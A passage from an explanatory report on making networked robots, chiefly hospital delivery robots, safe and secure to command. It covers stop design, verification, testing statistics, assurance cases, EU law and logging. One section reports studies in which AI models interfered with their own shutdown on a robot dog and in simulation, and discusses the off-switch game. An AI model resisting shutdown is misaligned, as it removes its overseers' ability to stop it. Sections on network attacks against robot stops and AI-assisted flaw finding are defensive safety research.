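The table separates traffic pauses from safety stops. A fleet manager may hold a robot at a junction dozens of times a day, and sending a nurse to release it each time would be impractical for a hospital. These pauses can therefore be category 2 stops that the fleet manager ends itself. If anyone presses the button during a pause, it becomes a safety stop, and the fleet manager no longer has the authority to end it.

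Remote senders also need to say why they want the robot to stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, and warns that stopping an action midway can create new risks. If the pharmacy cancels a delivery while the robot is halfway into a lift, the robot should clear the doorway first, but if a person is in the way, it should stop where it is. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points in a test and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. A hospital could run this test in one night and would probably find a few doorways that the plan doesn't cover.

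### Stopping the whole fleet

A fleet-wide stop is most useful when every robot has the same fault. Suppose a bad update makes each robot fail to detect a person once in every 500 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 robots would then have such a failure about every five hours. If engineers need ten hours to find the fault, stopping the fleet prevents about two failures, either of which could injure someone.

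All the robots stop wherever they are. If each one spends 3% of its time in a place where it mustn't stand, such as a lift doorway, about three of the 100 will be blocking something. Even a fleet of 20 has about a 46% chance of having at least one robot in such a place. Hospital staff can push a robot aside if its brakes release, but cars are much harder to move, as San Francisco's firefighters found during the power cut.

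Letting the robots park first usually adds very little risk. If 100 robots each drive for ten more seconds, they drive for about 17 minutes in total, and with this fault the chance of a failure in that time is about one in 1,800. A fleet therefore needs two commands. "Park" sends each robot to the nearest harmless place and suits faults such as a wrong map label or a bad delivery address. "Stop now" is for faults in the brakes or steering, or for an intruder who controls the driving software, because the robots can't then be relied on to park themselves.

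An attacker could use either command to halt every delivery in the building with one message. The hospital could require two people to approve a fleet-wide stop, each with a personal key that isn't stored on the server. If the second approval takes a minute, the risk of a failure during the wait is about one in 300 in this example. That risk is worth accepting to protect against a false stop, provided that anyone can still stop a single robot immediately.

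Restarting the robots takes longer than stopping them because staff have to check each one. At two minutes per robot, checking 100 takes over three hours of staff time. It would be sensible to restart one robot, then one ward, and then the rest, in case the repair hasn't worked.

### A protective stop in the wrong hands

Outsiders can use a robot's protective stop to keep its operators from using it. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, tested Raven II, a research robot for telesurgery, while students used it to move rubber blocks between pegs. Its software halted the arms to protect the patient, the staff and the machine. But the robot didn't check who had sent a command, so the researchers could trigger the halt over the network and keep anyone from properly resetting the robot. That would have made a real operation impossible to continue.

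Adding the missing check required few computing resources. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the traffic on an ordinary computer, processor use didn't noticeably rise and memory use grew by about 3 MB. They recommended authenticating every message as a minimum. Raven II is a laboratory system, so their findings don't show that surgical robots in hospitals had the same flaw, but the Vision 60's emergency stop had a similar one in 2026. Researchers are still working on detecting malicious commands to Raven II, as in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026).

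Even with authentication, jamming halts any robot that stops when it loses its link. If the robot carries on without the link, a remote stop may never reach it. Designers have to decide which failure is worse, and that depends on what happens when the robot stops. Halting a delivery robot is a nuisance, but a surgical arm that stops during an operation may leave the patient with an open wound.

The stop button on the robot's body needs no login, because only someone beside the robot can press it. A mischievous visitor can therefore stop only the robots within reach.

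### Keeping the stop out of the commander's reach

A stop is also unreliable if the software it is supposed to stop can change it. An AI model interfered with its shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on a physical robot dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*.

Unclear instructions may explain this result, rather than an attempt by the model to preserve itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind had explained earlier results of this kind that way. A model that must finish its task and also allow a shutdown may not be able to tell which comes first. A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tested this explanation with OpenAI's o4-mini in Palisade's original software-only set-up. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. When the instructions clearly gave shutdown top priority,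 it resisted in none of 100.

That supports the explanation reasonably well, but it comes from one model, and zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Palisade Research found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour on its robot but didn't eliminate it in simulation. Unclear instructions probably explain much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

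Under either explanation, whatever commands the robot must be unable to alter, delay or switch off the stop, because busy staff will sometimes give unclear instructions. On the medicine robot, the button can break the motors' power circuit without going through any software. The planner should not have permission to write to the safety controller. The remote helper's stop also needs a route that bypasses the fleet server, since an intruder on that server could discard the message.

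A stop is harder to trust on a humanoid, which needs software to stop without falling. The stopping program could run on an isolated chip, as a Simplex backup can, so that the planner can trigger it but not change it.

### When deferring to a fallible human pays

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always chooses correctly, letting her decide is never worse than the other options, because she will stop the action only if it is harmful and will always stop it if it is.

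Real people make mistakes, so the answer depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 30 and switching off is worth nothing. The robot is 80% sure that its delivery is correct, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e:

acting at once = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

letting the human decide = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

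The robot does better to defer to the human as long as she is wrong less than 43% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure, she has to be wrong less than about 3% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the danger that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off.

That certainty may be misplaced, which is a good reason not to let the medicine robot make this calculation about its own button. Making the robot doubt everything isn't a solution either, because too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found. In a hospital, such a robot would keep asking needless questions.

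The game is more helpful for deciding who should have a stop button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. The medicine robot is different because stopping it wastes so little time. If only one press in 100 prevents an injury and each of the others wastes five minutes, the hospital loses just over eight hours of robot time per injury prevented. Most hospitals would accept that, even if bored children made some of the presses. In a robotaxi on a ring road, the passengers' button should make the car pull over before it stops.

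## What proof to require before a networked robot works among people

A hospital can press the medicine robot's stop button on delivery day and measure how far the robot rolls before it stops. That measurement may mean little a year later, when the maker has replaced the planner twice, a new company supplies the remote helpers, and someone has published a flaw in the robot's wireless software.

Makers of factory machines are used to one assessment before sale, which gives the assessor a fixed design to test and lets the buyer know what the certificate covers. Critics want makers and hospitals to renew the evidence whenever the software, the threats or the people who command the robot change. The EU faced the same question when it revised its machinery law. A document on the revision, published by the Austrian Parliament, lists concerns that updates change how a machine behaves after its sale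 and that manufacturers may be unable to assess machine learning fully beforehand.

How recent the proof must be depends partly on the kind of evidence, since a braking test and a security test go out of date at different rates.

### Finding the dangerous commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, looks for hazards in the way a system is controlled. A team lists the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. For each command, it asks four questions. This is how they might apply when the fleet manager releases the next stretch of corridor:

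| When could the command be dangerous? | Example |
|---|---|
| When nobody gives it | The robot waits in a lift doorway |
| When somebody gives it | The robot drives into a corridor that cleaners have closed |
| When it comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot enters the lift lobby before a patient on a trolley has left |
| When it ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot keeps driving after the pharmacy has cancelled the order |

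The team then works out how each case could happen. The fleet manager might release the lobby because its last status report is 30 seconds old and shows the trolley somewhere else. The team could then require that the fleet manager never release the lobby based on a report more than two seconds old. A search for broken parts would miss this hazard because every part works as designed.

With four senders and five kinds of command, the team has up to 80 cases to discuss, which takes less than seven hours at five minutes each. STPA is therefore quick, but it gives no probabilities, and its results depend on who takes part. If no porter is in the room, the team may not learn that staff park linen trolleys around a certain corner. The team also has to meet again when a new sender is added, because that adds commands to the diagram.

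### Proving a small gate

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design obeys a stated rule in every possible case. It works best on small designs. Suppose a gate passes a command to the motors only if the signature is valid, the command hasn't expired, the destination matches, the safety filter accepts the motion and nobody has pressed stop. These five conditions have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a program can confirm that the gate opens in exactly one of them. If the gate must also remember ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone has reset an earlier stop, there are 32,768 combinations, which a computer can still check easily.

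A planner with a camera is far harder to verify. The number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels has about 740,000 digits, so there are too many to test. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks without trying every image, but they can't prove that a planner always recognises a clear corridor, partly because nobody can write a formula for what a clear corridor looks like.

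A proof also covers only the rule and the model of the world stated in it. In one test, Jäger and colleagues' robot strayed 11 metres from its path despite a proof, because the proof assumed that the wheels never slipped. Likewise, the gate's proof would still hold if a thief signed orders with a stolen key. The proof stays valid until someone changes the gate or the hardware or software it runs on, which is another reason to keep the gate small.

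### Watching the robot, then breaking it on purpose

Runtime verification compares what a robot actually does with a written rule. Unlike runtime assurance, it doesn't have to intervene. A hospital might require the robot to stand still within two seconds of losing its permission:

G(permission_ends → F[0,2] stopped)

G means "always", as in RoboGuard's constraints, and F[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds". Some monitors also report the margin by which the robot met the requirement. If the robot took 1.2 s to stop in January and 1.7 s in June, it passed both times, but the hospital should probably have the robot's brakes checked. The monitor checks only the trips that took place, and it relies on the robot's sensors. If the wheels lock and the robot slides across a wet floor, a monitor that reads only wheel speed will record a stop.

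In fault injection, engineers deliberately drop heartbeats, delay them by two seconds, freeze the camera image or switch off the key server, and check whether the robot reaches its fallback state. With 20 faults and ten minutes per test, testing each fault alone takes just over three hours. Testing all 190 pairs takes nearly 32 hours, and testing all 1,140 groups of three takes 190 hours. Teams therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and they can test only faults that somebody has thought of.

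In a penetration test, specialists attack the robot with its owner's permission. The test can prove that flaws exist, but finding none is only weak evidence that the robot is secure. If two teams test the robot separately, they can estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds ten, including six of the first team's 12. This suggests that the second team finds about half of all flaws, so its ten imply a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first.

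### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the robot completes 300 test deliveries without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials. The table applies it to the fleet's 500 deliveries a day:

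| Trials without a failure | Days to collect them | Failure rate still possible | Failures that would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Less than 1 | 1% | 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 1 every 2 days |
| 30,000 | 60 | 0.01% | 1 every 20 days |
| 300,000 | 600 | 0.001% | 1 every 200 days |

Three hundred trials may be plenty if "failure" means a late delivery, but even 30,000 are too few if it means running into a patient. For collisions, the hospital has to rely on other evidence, such as the gate's proof and the braking tests.

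The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If the team ran ten trials a night for 30 nights, but each night's lighting and floor made all ten succeed or fail together, it effectively has only 30 trials, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. Even many trials in an empty corridor reveal little about how the robot will perform during visiting hours.

An attacker looks for messages that the gate wrongly accepts. Suppose one message in a million is like this. A test with 300 random messages has a 0.03% chance of including one, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time. Security evidence therefore has to come from people who search for weaknesses, and their results don't convert into a failure rate.

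### The top of an assurance case

An assurance case joins these pieces into one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At the top is a claim specific enough to be wrong:

Robots running software version 4.2 are acceptably safe to carry medicine on floors 1 to 3 of this hospital, on orders from its pharmacy and fleet manager, with help from one named company.

If the version, the floors or the senders change, the claim no longer applies until someone has reviewed it. "Acceptably" also needs a definition, for example that the robots injure no more people per kilometre than porters with trolleys do. Beneath the top claim, the case might continue like this:

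| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No command can make the robot hit a person hard enough to injure them | Proof of the gate, and braking tests with a full load on a wet floor | Worn brakes, or an obstacle the scanner can't detect |
| The robot moves only with current permission | STPA, access tests and penetration tests | A newly found flaw, or staff who share a login |
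| It waits somewhere harmless when the link fails | Fault injection at every lift and fire door | Building work that changes its routes |
| Anyone nearby can stop it, and nobody can restart it remotely after a safety stop | Inspection of the wiring and tests of the button | An update that changes how the robot resets |
| The hospital will notice if any of this stops being true | Monitors, logs and a named person who can withdraw the robots | Nobody reads the alerts |

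The last row matters most to the dispute over renewal because in it the hospital states in advance what would change its mind. Without that row, the case would describe the robot only as it was on one day.

A long safety case can still rest on a weak argument. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A hospital should therefore pay someone independent to look for reasons to reject the robot, and the third column is a good place to start.

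### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary standard for industrial robots | Published February 2025 |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary series of standards on industrial cybersecurity | Published in parts |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | EU law | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU law | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
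| AI Act, as it affects machinery | EU law, working through the Machinery Regulation | New requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 treats remote command as a safety matter. ANSI lists remote operation as one of an industrial robot's three modes, and IDEC says the edition adds a clause on cybersecurity. According to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, the security requirements concern threats to the robot's safety, and the new robot classes have test methods. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) doesn't cover healthcare robots, so a hospital can apply these requirements only by writing them into its contract.

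IEC 62443 covers security more broadly. It requires a system to identify its users and devices, limit what each may do and protect its integrity. It also divides a network into zones and controls the connections between them, so that someone who breaks into the visitors' Wi-Fi doesn't reach the robots. The series defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against an attacker with simple means and general skills, level 3 against one who also has specialist knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 against one who has extensive resources as well.

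The Machinery Regulation is the most specific about remote command, and it probably applies to a hospital delivery robot sold in the EU. According to the text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official law site, connecting a remote device to a machine or losing the network must not create a hazard. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts, and neither operators nor the machine itself may change safety settings in ways that could be dangerous.

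For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation adopts much of the control engineers' position. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. The supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do so only while the machine's protective devices are working and its movement and working area are visible to the supervisor, directly or through a camera.

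A supervisor therefore could not redirect a delivery from Station 101 to Station 103. It is less clear whether the supervisor could give the robot permission to pass a wet-floor sign, which would neither start the robot nor move it to safety. A helper who steers the robot seems to count as a driver rather than a supervisor. A remotely driven machine must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal, in effect a heartbeat, within a specified time.

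The regulation also forbids a machine from operating when its supervisory function isn't active. Read strictly, this would require a robot to stop as soon as the link drops, even in a lift doorway, but the rule on lost networks forbids a hazardous stop. The law describes supervision as "non permanent", so short gaps are presumably acceptable. Official guidance on this point would help makers.

The regulation is weaker on authorisation. A remotely controlled machine must respond only to the intended control units, and makers must prevent unauthorised use where necessary. These rules identify the device but do not establish whether the person holding it may order a particular trip.

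Makers also have little time to learn what regulators will accept. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned in January that the European standards for meeting the security requirements were not expected before late 2026. Nemko, a certification company, describes one of them, prEN 50742, as still in development. Without such a standard, a maker has to show compliance by its own argument, and it can use an assurance case for this too.

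The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts in general. It requires makers to protect commands, programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised, and to handle newly found flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. Makers must already report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively using it, even if the robot was sold years ago.

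The AI Act originally applied directly to machinery with high-risk AI. The 2026 Omnibus amendment, also on EUR-Lex, moved machinery to a list of products for which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, such as those on human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says that in principle a maker will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This should reduce duplicate paperwork, but from January 2027 until as late as August 2028, the machinery rules will apply without most of the AI-specific ones.

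None of these EU laws binds a robot in a US hospital, though a buyer anywhere can copy their demands into a contract.

### Thirty-eight flaws in seven hours

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI security tool to test a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. Starting with only the product names, the tool helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours total, and the researchers rated 30 of them high or critical. Missing checks on the lawnmower exposed at least 267 robots in the maker's fleet to commands from outsiders.

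The researchers estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours, so the tool was nearly five times as fast. That speedup is impressive, but much smaller than they suggest in their summary, where they describe work that used to take "months". They didn't time either approach under controlled conditions. People also guided the tool, stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud services, and identified some flaws by analysing code without confirming them on a robot. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

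They also have a commercial interest, since most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool. A co-author's account, IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), ends with an offer of IOActive's security assessments. Still, the flaws were mostly basic, such as accepting commands without checking who had sent them, and other researchers could confirm them on the same products. IOActive found the same classes of flaw when it examined more than a dozen robots in 2017, so a lack of clever tools was probably never the main problem.

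Faster discovery of flaws shortens the useful life of a security certificate. If outsiders would have taken a year to find the first serious flaw in a newly certified robot, working five times as fast would cut that to about ten weeks. It could take even less time, because cheap tools let more people search. Security levels that depend on an attacker's skill also become harder to interpret, since a tool that supplies specialist knowledge could let a level 2 attacker work like a level 3 one.

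The maker can run the same tool first, and again every week, which is a strong reason to renew security evidence instead of relying on a certificate. But finding flaws helps only if someone repairs them. The researchers contacted all three makers, and the exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not pursuing reports of flaws. The researchers also chose not to have the 38 flaws added to the standard public list, which is another reason not to be reassured when a robot has no entries there.

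### Repairs that weaken the evidence

A certified robot can urgently need a software update. In 2026, Universal Robots fixed a critical flaw in the software that controls its industrial arms, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*. The software didn't properly check what it received over the network, so someone without a login could take over the controller. The attack worked only if an optional service was on and the attacker could reach it, but the researcher who found the flaw warned that reaching it might not be difficult because factory networks often lack internal divisions. An owner who refused the update to keep the tested version would have left the robot open to this attack.

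But every update makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant. If the maker updates the robots monthly, the fleet completes about 15,000 deliveries on each version. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.02%, or one failure every ten days. With weekly updates, it could be as high as about one every two or three days. Earlier records still count for parts that haven't changed, if the maker can show which parts those are. The Machinery Regulation helps because it requires a machine to be able to identify its safety software at any time.

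How much retesting to require depends on what the update does. If a known flaw gives attackers a 1% chance of getting in each week, a 60-day full reassessment leaves about an 8% chance of a break-in before the fix is installed, while three days of targeted tests leave about 0.4%. If a break-in and a faulty update would do similar harm, targeted testing is better unless it raises the chance of a serious fault by nearly eight percentage points. A full reassessment makes more sense for a new feature, because waiting only delays the feature.

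This works only if the maker ships security updates separately from new functions, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires where technically feasible. Hospitals should insist on this. They should also insist that the planner be kept separate from the gate and the safety controller, so that a new planner needs only new tests of its judgement.

After a substantial modification, a machine by law needs a new conformity assessment, and an operator who made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties, according to Motion and Mechatronics. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, so routine updates usually won't qualify. A hospital that connects its own AI planner to the robot might count as the robot's manufacturer under the law if the change creates a new hazard that requires extra protection.

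The AI Act's transitional rule spares old products a sudden reassessment, but it could discourage makers from improving them. Where the Act applies directly, makers can keep selling a high-risk model that was on the market before the new duties began, without meeting those duties, unless they significantly change its design. The Commission should avoid creating the same disincentive in the machinery rules, at least for changes that make a robot safer.

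### Who commanded the motion

Suppose the robot runs over a visitor's foot near Station 101. The fleet company blames the remote helper, the helper insists the robot was driving itself, and the maker suspects the hospital's map. Without good records, the cause may stay unclear, like the cause of the Wuhan outage.

Or proposes keeping a record of each "authorization event", the moment when a system decides whether a proposed action may become motion. It includes what the robot had observed, the proposed action, the limits in force, the evidence, the decision and any fallback. The decision can be to allow the action, modify it, block it, use a fallback or refer it to a person. For the visitor's foot, the hospital would need somewhat more:

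| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the trip? | The signed order, linked to one person's login |
| Who or what chose the motion? | The planner's proposal or the helper's commands, with the software version and the source of each value |
| Why did the robot allow it? | The result of each check, and the map and sensor readings it used |
| What did the wheels do? | The final motor command and the measured speed |
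| Did anyone try to stop it? | Every press and stop message, with the times of sending and arrival |

The last two rows need accurate clocks. If the fleet server's clock runs half a second ahead of the robot's, a stop message sent just before the accident can seem to have come after it. The robot covers 0.6 m in that half second, enough to confuse a reconstruction of the accident.

Whoever is at fault may want to alter the log. A common protection is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that changing an old entry breaks every later code. If the robot also sends its latest code to a hospital server once a minute, even the maker can't rewrite older entries unnoticed. This proves that nobody changed the entries afterwards, but they may have been wrong when they were recorded, for example because five nurses shared one login and the log named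 the wrong one.

Steering commands take little space to store. Twenty commands a second, at 200 bytes each, come to about 115 MB in an eight-hour day. A fleet of 100 robots would fill roughly 4 TB in a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Video takes far more space and shows patients, so the hospital might keep only the 30 seconds before and after a collision or safety stop.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires some of these records. A machine's log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on their safety software's decisions for one year. Both sets of records exist only to show authorities that the machine complies with the law, and neither clearly includes an ordinary order to drive to Station 101. A hospital that wants to know who gave that order should make access to the full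 log a term of its purchase contract, and keep its own copy in case the maker closes or becomes a suspect.
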